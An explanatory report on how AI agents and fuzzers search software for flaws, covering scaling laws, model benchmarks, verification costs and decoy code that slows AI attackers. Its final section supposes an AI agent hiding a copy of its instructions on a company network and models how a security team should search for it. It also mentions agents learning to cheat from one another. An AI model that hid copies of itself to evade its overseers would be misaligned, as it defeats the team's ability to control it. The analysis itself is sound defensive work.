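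The counting method may also exaggerate the contrast. A report matched the reference set if it named the right type of flaw, even in the wrong place. Unmatched reports counted as the same finding only if they gave the same flaw type, file and line. The study could therefore count one unmatched finding several times if a model gave a slightly different line in each run.

Stable findings give a defender consistent results but make repeat runs less useful. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched the same 25 reference findings in every run and no others, so four extra runs added nothing from the reference set. In the formula, *r* was close to one and the remaining reference findings were in the blind spot. Repeat runs of the noisier models produced many new reports, but someone would have to check which were real.

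Repetition helped more in Simecek and colleagues' test. On average, one run found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four. When a model found a flaw at least once, it missed that flaw in at least one other run 62% of the time. The flaws in their test came from large, real programs, whereas Snyk's projects were small and included many familiar errors. *r* may be lower for harder flaws, which would leave more for extra runs to find. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) likewise found that no model gave consistent results over three repetitions.

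### What communication adds and risks

Agents can avoid duplicating each other's work with little effort by communicating. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. An agent claimed a task by placing a small text file in a shared folder, and any other agent that tried to claim the same task had to choose a different one. This worked as long as there were many separate errors to fix.

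The agents could no longer divide the work when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was a single large task. All 16 ran into the same error, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and the new compiler handle a random selection. If the kernel failed, the error involved the randomly selected files, so different agents could find different errors without exchanging messages.

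If a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere, dividing the search so that agents never overlap at most halves the average search time of a large team that searches at random, and it does not change β. Communication helps an attacker more after one agent has succeeded, because that agent can share the way in with all the others at once.

Agents can pass on mistakes just as quickly. Suppose an agent examines the login page, overlooks a flaw and writes in the shared notes that the page is safe. If the others believe it, they stop looking there and the whole team misses the flaw. Agents can also learn to cheat from one another.

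Whether sharing notes helps depends on team size. Suppose sharing makes each agent as useful as two, but there is a 10% chance that a wrong note steers everyone away from a flaw they could have found. With β = 0.4 and *r* = 0.05 as before, sharing raises five agents' chance of finding the flaw from 14% to 22%. It lowers a hundred agents' chance from 60% to 54%, because they had already reached their ceiling and wrong notes reduce that ceiling. Under these assumptions, sharing lowers the chance of finding the flaw for teams of 43 or more agents.

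A large team can avoid much of this harm if its agents share which files they are working on but not their verdicts. The team can then have a different model search the files where the first model found nothing, without seeing the first model's notes.

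## How many more flaws a larger search finds

If one machine finds ten flaws in a week, two machines will usually find fewer than twenty. The easiest flaws turn up first, and much of the extra effort then goes into finding them again or looking for harder ones. The clearest measurements of these diminishing returns come from random testing, a method much older than AI agents. In recent tests on the Windows kernel, some AI models, but not others, showed the same pattern.

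### Random testing of programs

Fuzzing tests a program automatically by running it on large numbers of random inputs and recording which ones make it crash. A crash may come from a harmless mistake or may reveal a flaw. The simplest fuzzers generate each input independently of earlier ones. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the program and create further inputs by making small random changes to it.

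Google runs fuzzers on open-source software through a service named OSS-Fuzz. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects. The fuzzers found bugs at a high rate soon after a project joined, because many bugs had built up before then. Later sessions continued to reach new code.

### Two laws of fuzzing

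Google was already using more than 25,000 machines when Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what more machines would achieve. Their tests of nearly 300 programs used over four years of processor time. They tested the largest group, 263 OSS-Fuzz programs, four times, for six hours each time. They tested another 25 programs, each with a known flaw, twenty times.

They divided the recorded times instead of running the tests on more machines, so a crash after 60 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after 30 minutes on two. A "machine" in their results is therefore a unit of speed, and the calculation assumes that machines share all their findings without slowing down.

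One of their laws is that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. By this law, 512 machines would find in less than a minute the flaws that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. That figure comes from dividing the single machine's time by the number of machines, so it isn't independent evidence about real groups of machines.

The other law is that each additional flaw requires exponentially more machines. Going from one machine to two added about as many flaws as going from 16 to 32. This result depends on the data, because the crashes could have been spread over time differently. For the 25 programs with known flaws, a straight line relating the number of additional flaws to the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation.

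The pattern was less regular when Böhme and Falk measured how much code the fuzzer reached. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the file-reading library LibXML2, progress unexpectedly sped up. A three-month run showed two phases, each fitting a straight line with a different slope.

### Why each doubling adds about the same number

Böhme and Falk explain the law by the unequal rarity of flaws. If a random input exposes flaw *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

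*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*].

Each term rises from near zero to near one around the point where the search has made enough attempts to expect to find that flaw. If a few flaws are common and each further one is much rarer than the last, these points are evenly spaced on a scale where each step doubles the number of attempts.

Suppose one machine takes two hours on average to find the first flaw in a program, four hours for the second, eight for the third, and so on without end. In 16 hours it finds 4.3 flaws on average. With two machines, each flaw takes half as long. The second flaw is now as easy as the first was before, the third is as easy as the second was, and so on, so the new list is the old one with one very easy flaw added at the top. The average number found therefore rises by almost exactly one:

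| Machines | Flaws found in 16 hours | Time to find 4.3 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 16 hours |
| 2 | 5.3 | 8 hours |
| 32 | 9.3 | 30 minutes |
| 1,024 | 14.3 | 56 seconds |

The law fails if all flaws are equally rare. With 20 flaws that each take one machine 160 hours on average, one machine finds 1.9 in 16 hours, two find 3.6 and ten find 12.6. A hundred machines find nearly all 20, and further machines add almost nothing. In Böhme and Falk's simulations, the law emerged from flaws of unequal rarity, drawn at random from a range of 32 doublings. With a single flaw, the chance of discovery followed an S-shaped curve, but with 1,000 flaws the curves added up to an almost straight line. The gamma distribution used earlier for an unknown search rate also implies a few easy flaws and many hard ones.

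In the example with ever rarer flaws, a defender can greatly reduce the number of flaws a small attacker finds. Suppose the company searches for 16 hours with 1,024 machines and repairs everything it finds. A criminal who then searches for 16 hours with one machine and the same fuzzer has about one chance in 700 of finding a flaw that the company missed. Before the repairs, the same search would have found 4.3 flaws on average. But a criminal with 1,024 machines still finds an average of one remaining flaw, even if both sides search ten times as hard.

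Böhme and Falk give a similar example in which Google runs a fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs, and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month. This protection depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer, because flaws that are extremely rare for one searcher may be common for another. Several security researchers who commented on the results argued that a better fuzzer would be more useful than more machines.

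### When parallel fuzzers do better

Real machines have to spend time sharing what they find. In a small trial by Böhme and Falk, 32 modern fuzzers that did not share their useful inputs did little better than 32 of the simplest fuzzers. Böhme and Falk therefore treated their estimate of the computing power needed to find each new flaw as a lower bound.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *UniFuzz* that many processor cores can do better than one core with the same total running time. Their system has a central scheduler that removes duplicate inputs and gives each core a new task on request. Exchanging information took only about 0.4% of the time. In tests on 12 programs, using one to 128 cores, the speed-up was larger than the number of cores.

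A single core may spend a long time on unpromising inputs before it reaches a useful one, while many cores can try different inputs at once and share the best. Whatever the cause, the result shows that Böhme and Falk's figures are not a strict lower bound. The effect changes the number of flaws found much less than the time needed to find them. If 128 cores did the work of 256 in the example above, they would find one extra flaw.

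### Faster searchers and more inventive ones

Fuzzing results say little about searchers that can reason about a program. In July 2022, before AI agents could do this kind of work well, Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compared fuzzers with people using a formula for the number of new flaws found per week:

*R* = *C* × *t*^(−α).

*C* is the initial rate of discovery, and α measures how much harder each next flaw is to find than the last. A larger α means that discoveries become rare sooner. Both depend on the software and the searcher.

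Earlier experiments gave an α of between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers. For participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, α was about 0.4. Lohn and Jackson estimated a *C* of about 85 for fuzzing the video program FFmpeg and about 6 for the bounty hunters. The fuzzer therefore finds flaws much faster at first but runs out of new ones within months. The α of 0.4 is for a whole crowd, whose members probably have different skills, so a single person might run out sooner.

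When α is below 1, the total found after *T* weeks is *C* × *T*^(1−α)/(1−α). Each doubling of the search time adds 2^(1−α) times as many flaws as the doubling before. This factor is about 1.5 for the bounty hunters. It is 1 when α = 1, which is Böhme and Falk's law, and below 1 when α is above 1.

A searcher that is ten times faster finds in one week what it would otherwise find in ten. With α = 0.4, its total is always 10^0.6, or about four, times as large. Lohn and Jackson also considered an AI system that starts at the same rate as the bounty hunters but has an α ten times smaller. Their formula gives these totals:

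| Search time | Bounty hunters | Ten times faster | α ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 40 | 6 |
| 1 year | 107 | 426 | 277 |
| 10 years | 426 | 1,697 | 2,531 |

The faster searcher has found more flaws in total for about the first three years. But after 46 weeks the more inventive one is finding new flaws at a higher rate, and that gap keeps widening. A defender with a month to test a product before release would prefer the faster searcher, while one who must maintain it for ten years has more reason to worry about an inventive attacker.

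When α is above one, extra speed mostly brings forward discoveries that the searcher would have made anyway. Lohn and Jackson thought this favored defenders, because a fast fuzzer can find most of the flaws within its reach before release, leaving few for attackers. They feared that more inventive tools would keep finding flaws for defenders to repair. But fuzzing uses up only the flaws that fuzzers can find. If attackers have more inventive tools, defenders who avoid such tools will leave them the flaws that fuzzers miss.

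### Seven AI models on the Windows kernel

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepBinary, a benchmark that can be used to test both models on AI agents. An agent receives one compiled component of the Windows kernel, without the source code. It has tools for reading the component and running experiments on an isolated test computer, but no hint of where the flaws are. It has to report as many distinct flaws as it can and demonstrate each with a crash.

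The researchers ran seven models on 12 components, for 84 campaigns with a budget of three million output tokens each. The agents found 248 flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 56 and xAI's Grok 4.7 found 25. The others found between four and 19 each.

For three of the models, Kim and colleagues give the number of new flaws in each successive million tokens per campaign. The last column of the table shows what Lohn and Jackson's formula predicts for the third million if α is chosen to fit the first two:

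| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Predicted third million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | 17 |

Returns for Grok and DeepSeek fell faster than the formula predicts, although with such small numbers chance could explain the difference. After two million tokens, DeepSeek seemed the most inventive of the three, with an α of 0.23 compared with 0.48 for Sol, but the third million reversed that order.

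Sol's 43 flaws in the third million fit neither model. Böhme and Falk's law predicts that the third million adds only 58% as many flaws as the second, because going from two million to three is slightly more than half a doubling. Lohn and Jackson's formula also rules out an increase, as long as α is positive.

Sol's result may not be due to chance. The researchers ran Sol again, three times with each of three programs for reading compiled code, using up to two million tokens per run. With the program from the main comparison, Sol averaged 46 flaws in the first million tokens and 24 in the second. With another, Binary Ninja, it averaged 41 and then 46.

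An agent can learn how a component works and use that knowledge later, whereas a simple fuzzer starts over with each input. Discoveries may also come late because investigations take a long time. Kimi K3 found eight of its 15 flaws in the last million tokens, and typically used 931,000 tokens between first reading a faulty function and reporting the flaw. For Sol, the typical figure was no more than 228,000, so this delay probably explains less of its late increase.

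A defender who stops searching when the rate of new flaws falls may therefore stop too early. Sol and Grok each found fewer than half as many flaws in their second million tokens as in their first. But in the third million, one of them found 43 more flaws and the other found one.

### Skill or speed

More tokens would not easily make up for the difference between these models. If Grok kept finding flaws along the curve that fits its first two million tokens, it would need about 12 million tokens per campaign to find the 51 flaws that Sol found in its first million. It would probably need even more, because it fell below that curve in its third million.

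The models often looked in the right place and missed the flaw. Of the 248 findings, 110 still caused a crash on a version of Windows from nine months later. For 77 of these 110, another model had opened the same function by the same point in its token budget but never reported a flaw there. In one case, GLM 5.3 reported a flaw after about 600,000 tokens in a function that all six other models had opened within their first 58,000.

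The overlook probability varied widely between models. The seven models together found flaws in 154 functions. GLM opened 113 of these functions but reported flaws in only 13, while Opus opened 90 and reported flaws in 52. Across the campaigns, the number of functions an agent opened had almost no relation to the number of flaws it found, so an agent would gain little from just reading more code faster.

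These figures may overstate how careless the models were. An agent may have opened a function without studying it closely, or suspected a flaw but failed to produce the crash it needed for a valid report. A repeat run might also have found what the first one missed. The additional runs of Sol found 76 flaws that were not in the main comparison and still crashed the later version of Windows, and 58 of them turned up in only one run. A miss therefore doesn't prove that a model can't find the flaw, and only some of these misses are blind spots that all copies of a model share.

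Counting experiments is a better way to separate speed from skill. Kim and colleagues calculate the number of flaws by multiplying the number of experiments, the share of experiments that crash the system, and the number of distinct flaws per crash. Sol's advantage over GLM came almost entirely from skill. The two ran about the same number of experiments (13,300 for Sol and 12,600 for GLM), but Sol's caused 431 crashes and revealed 116 flaws, while GLM's caused 76 crashes and revealed 13 flaws.

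Sol's advantage over Opus came from making more attempts. Both models had about 3.2 crashes per 100 experiments, but Sol used fewer tokens on each experiment and ran 2.4 times as many. The extra experiments helped only in three components that read the contents of disks, where Sol found 99 flaws and Opus found 39. In the other nine components, each model found 17 flaws, although Sol ran twice as many experiments. Extra attempts help more where there are many flaws that the searcher is able to find.

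The number of flaws an agent finds depends on its tools as well as its model. When Kim and colleagues took away Sol's main program for reading compiled code, Sol ran about 30% more experiments but found 67% fewer flaws. Anyone forecasting from the number of experiments alone would have expected it to find more.

The three disk components account for 186 of the 248 findings, so the totals mostly describe one kind of software. The main comparison had only one campaign for each model and component. In the repeat runs, Sol's highest and lowest totals with the same tools differed by at most 21% of their average, but nobody has measured how much the other models vary. OpenAI supported the experiments with a grant, and GPT-6 Sol judged all the reports, including its own. In tests with known answers, Claude Opus 5 reached nearly the same verdicts as Sol, and human reviewers corrected only ten of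 the 334 verdicts in the main comparison.

Between January and September 2026, Microsoft repaired 228 flaws that had been present in the tested components. The seven models together had found only 58 of them. Someone was able to find the other 170, but the agents did not find them within their budgets.

### Searches of real software

OpenAI has since carried out a much larger search. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which it published in November 2026, reports that a single run of its cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel confirmed 948 flaws and wrote a repair for each. Each flaw can give someone with limited access to a computer greater control over it. The run cost about $1.2 million at OpenAI's prices for its models, or about $1,280 per flaw.

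Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already discussing a third of these flaws publicly. Counting only the others raises the run's cost per flaw to about $1,900.

The next flaw would probably cost more than the average. In Lohn and Jackson's formula, the cost of the next flaw is the average cost divided by 1 − α. If the average is $1,280, the next flaw would cost about $2,100 if α is 0.4 and $12,800 if α is 0.9. OpenAI could not estimate α from the total for one run. It would have to record how much it had spent by the time it found each flaw. Even then, the estimate can fail for a model that becomes more productive as it works, as the DeepBinary results show.

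A defender can also search many programs lightly instead of one program deeply. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) searched more than 4,000 open-source projects with three desktop computers. Conventional programs picked out suspicious functions, and a small AI model ranked them so that stronger agents and human reviewers could check the most promising first. Although the small model was barely better than chance at telling a faulty function from its repaired version, the system led to 187 confirmed flaws. This fits Böhme and Falk's results, which suggest that the first flaws in a program nobody has searched thoroughly are the easiest to find.

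The effect of all such searches is now visible in public records. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaws found. The number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from the report cited by Greig (2026) in *Google*. Half of the flaws discovered with AI can let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's computer, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

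These figures don't show how the number of flaws found grows with effort, because nobody knows how much effort went into the searches. If searchers had used the same tools on the same software, and each doubling of effort had added only a fixed number of flaws, disclosures would probably have doubled in seven months only if effort had grown enormously. More capable models and searches of previously neglected software are more likely explanations. Software also keeps changing, which gives searchers new flaws to find. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 77% of the bugs that fuzzers found came from recent code changes.

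The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown less than the number that searchers disclose. Google counted 141 disclosed flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Its researchers attribute the increase mainly to attackers exploiting selected high-risk flaws faster, not to a surge in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers.

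## The cost of checking suspected flaws

An agent looking for flaws first forms a suspicion, for instance when it notices that a program copies data without checking its length. It then verifies the suspicion by tracing how data could reach that point, running the program, and building an input that makes it fail. Verifying a suspicion takes much more work than forming one, so a faster agent may mainly produce a longer list of things to check.

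### Where the effort goes

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, recorded 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for flaws. The same model then sorted the steps of each run into forming suspicions, verifying them and other work. Verification took 73.8% of the running time and forming suspicions took 7.3%. Verifying one suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions and began to verify 24. Across all runs, it abandoned 63% of its verifications before reaching a conclusion.

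If everything except verification became ten times faster, a search that used to take 100 hours would still need 73.8 hours for verification and 2.6 hours for the rest, making it only about 1.3 times faster overall. In the earlier example of a flaw with a search rate of 0.05 a week, the chance of finding it within a week would rise from 4.9% to 6.3%, compared with 39% if the whole search became ten times faster. Making only verification ten times faster would make the search about three times faster.

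The 73.8% is an upper bound, because Zhang and colleagues counted every ambiguous step as verification. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) classifies the work differently. It covers 200 runs in which one of four agent programs had to trigger a flaw in a C or C++ project. Locating and understanding code used 43.1% of the tokens, and reasoning about a possible flaw and how to trigger it used another 17.3%.

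These results seem to weaken the case that verification dominates, but an agent may read code either to form a suspicion or to check one. Lu and Chen at first counted much of the reading that tested a particular suspicion as general understanding. When they corrected this, the share for reasoning about flaws rose from 4.8% to 17.3%. Token counts also leave out the time an agent spends waiting for a program to run. If all the general reading counts as part of forming suspicions, forming them with a tenth of the tokens would cut total token use by 39%, a much larger saving than the running times imply.

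The agents used the most tokens on reading, but Lu and Chen attributed more of the blame for the 67 failed runs to reasoning about the flaw and its trigger (40%) than to locating and understanding code (28%). In 38 of the failed runs, there was no sign that the agent ever got a result from running a test input.

### How far to trust a cheap test

Classical search theory allows for a searcher who overlooks the target. *Optimal Discrete Search with Imperfect Specificity* (Kress, Lin and Szechtman, 2007) ext 

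ends it to searchers who also raise false alarms. A test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a place that contains a flaw, or one minus the overlook probability, and its specificity is the chance that it passes a place that doesn't.

Suppose a company scans 10,000 functions, of which 1% have a flaw, with a test that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The test flags 90 of the 100 faulty functions. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged functions have a flaw, so a positive result means a 15% chance of a real one. This is Bayes' rule:

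*P*(flaw | positive) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

The false alarms outnumber the real flaws because so many of the functions are sound. A specificity of 95%, meaning a false-positive rate of 5%, is also optimistic. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (May 2026) reports false-positive rates of 15% to 46% for leading general models. At those rates, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance that a flagged function has a real flaw would be between 2% and 6%.

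Someone has to read all these reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the data-transfer program curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions had pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Reports that match no known flaw can still be real, though. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a reviewer would have had to read about eight findings from the scanner Creed for each known flaw it found. But when the researchers checked the first finding for each of 50 functions, 37 were real, including 14 that were missing from the list of known flaws.

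A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Running another such test of the same quality on the 585 flagged functions would leave 81 real flaws and about 25 false alarms, so a function flagged twice would have a 77% chance of being flawed. Asking more copies of a model may help much less. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, all endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that it did not exist.

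### Which suspicions to check

A defender who can't afford to verify every suspicion has to choose. Grabchak, Li and Sonin (2026), in *The Test and Find Model*, give a rule for this. A searcher runs a cheap, imperfect test on every place and then has a limited number of tags to put on places that may contain an object. The tags can stand for expensive checks. If a place has a chance *p* of containing a flaw after all the cheap tests, a correct choice earns *c* and a wrong one costs *d*, the expected reward is

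*R* = *cp* − *d*(1 − *p*).

The searcher should check the places with the highest *R*, and leave checks unused when no remaining place has a positive *R*. A place is worth checking only if *p* exceeds *d*/(*c* + *d*).

Suppose a wasted check costs 5 units and the company has these suspicions:

| Place | Chance of a flaw | Reward if found | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | 5% | 200 | 5.25 |
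| Refund form | 15% | 60 | 4.75 |
| Report generator | 40% | 10 | 1.00 |
| Logo upload | 15% | 10 | −2.75 |

If the company can make only two checks, it should examine the login page and the refund form, even though the report generator is the most likely to have a flaw. If the login page has had many flaws before, it may still be the first place to check even after passing the cheap test. If the company can make four checks, it should make only three of them.

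Sometimes the best choice is to check nothing, even when a flaw certainly exists. In one of Grabchak and colleagues' examples, exactly one of two boxes holds the object. The rewards for correctly tagging the first and second boxes are 2 and 3, and the penalties for wrongly tagging them are 2 and 5. If both tests are positive and the first box has a 45% chance of holding the object, the expected rewards are −0.2 and −0.6, so the searcher should tag neither.

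The rule requires good estimates of the chances, rewards and error rates. It also assumes that the tests err independently and that no opponent chooses the hiding place. The searcher doesn't need to know the number of flaws, only how likely each number is.

*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a cheap model reads every file and lists suspected flaws. The system ranks them by whether a test program can reach the code, how severe the flaw would be and how confident the model is. A stronger model then tries to build an input that triggers each of the top-ranked flaws, and a program that detects memory errors confirms the result. The system found 19 previously unknown flaws for about $300 in seven projects that other researchers had tested automatically for years.

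Forming and ranking the suspicions cost $12.07 per project and verifying them cost $30.79, so verification took 72% of the money even after the ranking. With this verification, the system reported no false alarms. In a separate test on 100 projects, between 28% and 60% of the flaws claimed by three general coding agents were invalid. Fewer false alarms leave a defender more time for the backlog of confirmed flaws.

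This kind of proof works for memory errors because a program can detect them. Hou and colleagues note that broken business rules lack a similarly reliable check. Flaws in oversight may be even harder to verify because human reviewers are inconsistent.

Ranked suspicions can also mislead. Lu and Chen gave the suspicions that Revelio generates to their four agent programs. For three of them, the suspicions were unsuitable in 25 of 30 runs, often because they concerned a different flaw or left out a condition needed to trigger it. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on all ten tasks with the suspicions and on eight without them. Its main model cost 39% less, but generating the suspicions raised the total cost by 15%. Across the four cost-saving methods they tested, only 39 of 160 runs succeeded at a lower cost than a successful run without the method. Lu and Chen ran each combination of program,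 task and method once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Broad targets

Agents often choose badly where to look when nobody tells them. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident. Three leading models from 2025 each solved nine of the ten when given one site at a time. Given the whole domain that hosted the sites, they no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

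The agents jumped between sites, tried superficial tests and rarely followed a promising lead far enough. A human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared, which is closer to the Test and Find rule. The penalty for a broad target may be smaller for newer models or for agents designed to handle several targets. Even in this test, each success on the broad target cost only $1 to $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

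A narrow starting point can be worse than a broad one if it leaves out the flaw. In a real investigation, researchers gave an agent three web directories that an earlier scan had found. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, mostly looking for sophisticated flaws in those directories, and found nothing. A person then ran a larger scan and, in about five minutes, found an administration page that still accepted its default password. The agent had failed because the earlier scan missed that page.

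### Code that looks vulnerable

If verification limits attackers, a defender can slow them down by giving them more to verify. Zhang and colleagues propose adding decoys to a program, in the form of safe code that looks vulnerable. These decoys are meant to waste an attacker's effort, unlike the dummies in Tatsuno and Kisi's model, which the searchers scattered to measure their own search. The defender doesn't need to know where the real flaws are.

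Each decoy in the RedHerring system imitates the path from outside input to a dangerous operation in a real past flaw. A condition that no input can satisfy blocks the path. The defender can easily prove that the condition is impossible to satisfy, but the attacker can't.

One such condition uses the remainders of square numbers. Suppose the dangerous code runs only if *x*² leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Someone who knows that 21 = 3 × 7 can see that this never happens, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, while any number that leaves 5 when divided by 21 leaves 2 when divided by 3. For 21, trying every remainder would also show this. RedHerring uses a number more than 600 digits long, the product of two secret primes, and the best known way to tell whether the code can ever run is to find those primes.

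Zhang and colleagues added five decoys to each of 70 versions of open-source programs and gave five models up to three hours per search. With the decoys, the agents confirmed 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws, depending on the model. The models used 30.6% to 51.5% of their output tokens on the decoys, and those that used more lost more findings. In one run, the agent suspected that one decoy was misleading but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs, none of which caused a crash.

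Both parts of the decoy mattered. Harmless code behind a simple condition used more tokens than either part alone, but it reduced discoveries the least. Agents read it without suspecting a flaw, so it interfered less with verifying real flaws.

Decoys delay an attacker without removing any flaw. If they absorb half of the attacker's effort, the attacker needs twice as long for the same chance of success. The experiment used only models with downloadable weights, ran each configuration once and forbade the agents to use fuzzers. A fuzzer doesn't investigate suspected flaws, so convincing decoys would probably distract it much less.

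### Recognising decoys

Attackers may learn to recognise decoys. When Zhang and colleagues told Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain some, the reduction shrank from 60.4% to 37.2%. The warning also reduced the number of flaws the model found in code without decoys, presumably because it treated more real flaws as possible decoys. People can react similarly. *Rouxii* (2026) cites an experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which those who merely heard there might be deception made less progress and worked harder.

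A general warning is a weak test of this objection, because an attacker could also describe the decoys to the agent. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI hacking agent identified honeypots, fake systems that lure attackers, in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, and in 19% without them. RedHerring's decoys are better disguised than a typical honeypot, but they have recognisable features too. In one example, the program repeats a four-byte size value to fill 256 bytes and then squares the result, which ordinary code has little reason to do. An attacker who skipped every path with such arithmetic would miss few real flaws, unless the program contains a lot of encryption.

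Zhang and colleagues removed the version history from the code they gave the agents. For many open-source programs, though, an attacker could download a version from before the decoys were added and search that, or compare the two versions, and so might not need to recognise the arithmetic.

The decoys could also add work to the company's own search, but it can avoid most of this by having its agents search a copy without them, which has the same real flaws. Preparing the decoys for all 70 programs took 30 hours, and adding them took about 69 minutes per program. The decoys increased the source code by 13.8% and slowed the programs by less than 1%. Developers would then have to maintain the extra code or keep a clean version that attackers might steal.

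Outside volunteers and bounty hunters are worse off because they don't have the clean copy or the secret primes. If decoys halve the number of flaws they find, the company loses half of their help, and it may also receive more false reports. Decoys therefore make the most sense for code that few honest outsiders examine, such as a private program whose owner fears theft. Decoys could easily do more harm than good in a public project that depends on volunteers to find its flaws.

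## When an opponent chooses the hiding place

When an AI agent has hidden a copy of its instructions on a company's network, the security team needs a search method that works well even if the agent knows what it is. Bram's box game shows how to find such a method.

### Two boxes

Suppose the copy is either on a shared drive, which takes one hour to search, or in a backup archive, which takes three. Searching the right place always reveals the copy. The agent wants the average search to last as long as possible, and the team wants it to be as short as possible. The search takes this many hours:

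| | Copy on the drive | Copy in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Drive first | 1 | 4 |
| Archive first | 4 | 3 |

If the team always uses the same order, the agent can make every search take four hours by choosing the place the team searches last.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent uses the drive. Searching the drive first then takes *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p* hours on average, and searching the archive first takes 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. A team that knows *p* will choose the quicker order, so the agent does best when the two averages are equal. This happens at *p* = 1/4, where both orders take 3.25 hours on average.

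The same calculation works for the team. If it starts with the drive with probability *q*, it needs an average of 4 − 3*q* hours to find a copy on the drive and 3 + *q* hours to find one in the archive. With *q* = 1/4, it needs an average of 3.25 hours wherever the copy is. Each side can guarantee this average, so 3.25 hours is the value of the game.

The team therefore starts with the slow archive three times out of four. It loses no time by doing this when the agent plays well, because both orders then take equally long. If the team started with the drive more often, the agent could respond by always using the archive.

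### More boxes and more copies

Lidbetter gives the solution for any number of boxes when a look never misses. If the search costs are *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ and add up to *T*, the hider should use each box with probability proportional to its cost. The value is

*V* = ½ (*T* + (*t*₁² + … + *t*ₙ²)/*T*).

Against this hider, every search order takes the same time on average. If the searcher opens box *i* before box *j*, the time *t*ᵢ is wasted whenever the object is in *j*, which adds *t*ᵢ*t*ⱼ/*T* to the average. Opening *j* first adds the same amount. The searcher can guarantee *V* by arranging the boxes in a circle, choosing the starting box with probability proportional to the time it takes to open, and opening the rest in order around the circle.

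With *n* boxes that each take one unit of effort to search, *V* is (*n* + 1)/2, so finding a file in one of 100 equal folders takes 50.5 openings on average. *V* is always more than half of *T*, so no search order can save, on average, half the effort of a complete search against a good hider.

If the team searches everywhere ten times faster, the value falls tenfold and the agent's best probabilities stay the same. But if only the archive search speeds up, from three hours to 20 minutes, the agent should use the drive three quarters of the time. The value then falls from 3.25 hours to 65 minutes, so a ninefold speedup in the archive makes the whole search only three times faster.

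An agent can also store several copies. With a third place that takes four hours to search, the total search time is eight hours, and the team takes 5.6 hours on average to find one copy. If there are two copies in different places and the team has to find both, the average is 7.4 hours, which is close to the time needed to search everything. The agent should choose each pair of places with probability proportional to the product of their search times. Finding one copy then gives the team no advantage in looking for the other, because the other is still hidden in the best way among the remaining places.

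The game is more complicated when two objects can share a box. *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look Search Game with Three Boxes* (2026) solves such a game for three boxes with any costs, where the searcher already has 42 distinct plans to consider.

### When a look can miss

If the team can overlook the copy, it may have to search the same place several times. If it knows how likely the copy is to be in each place, perhaps from earlier incidents, the best rule is to search next wherever the chance of success per unit of time is highest. This is *pd*/*t*, where *p* is the current probability that the copy is there, *d* is the chance that a look finds it if it is, and *t* is the time a look takes.

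Swapping two consecutive looks in different places shows why. The first look takes time *t*₁ and has a chance *a* of finding the copy, and the second takes *t*₂ and has a chance *b*. In this order, the first look delays any success of the second by *t*₁, which adds *bt*₁ to the average search time. The reverse order adds *at*₂ instead. The first look should therefore stay first if *a*/*t*₁ is greater than *b*/*t*₂.

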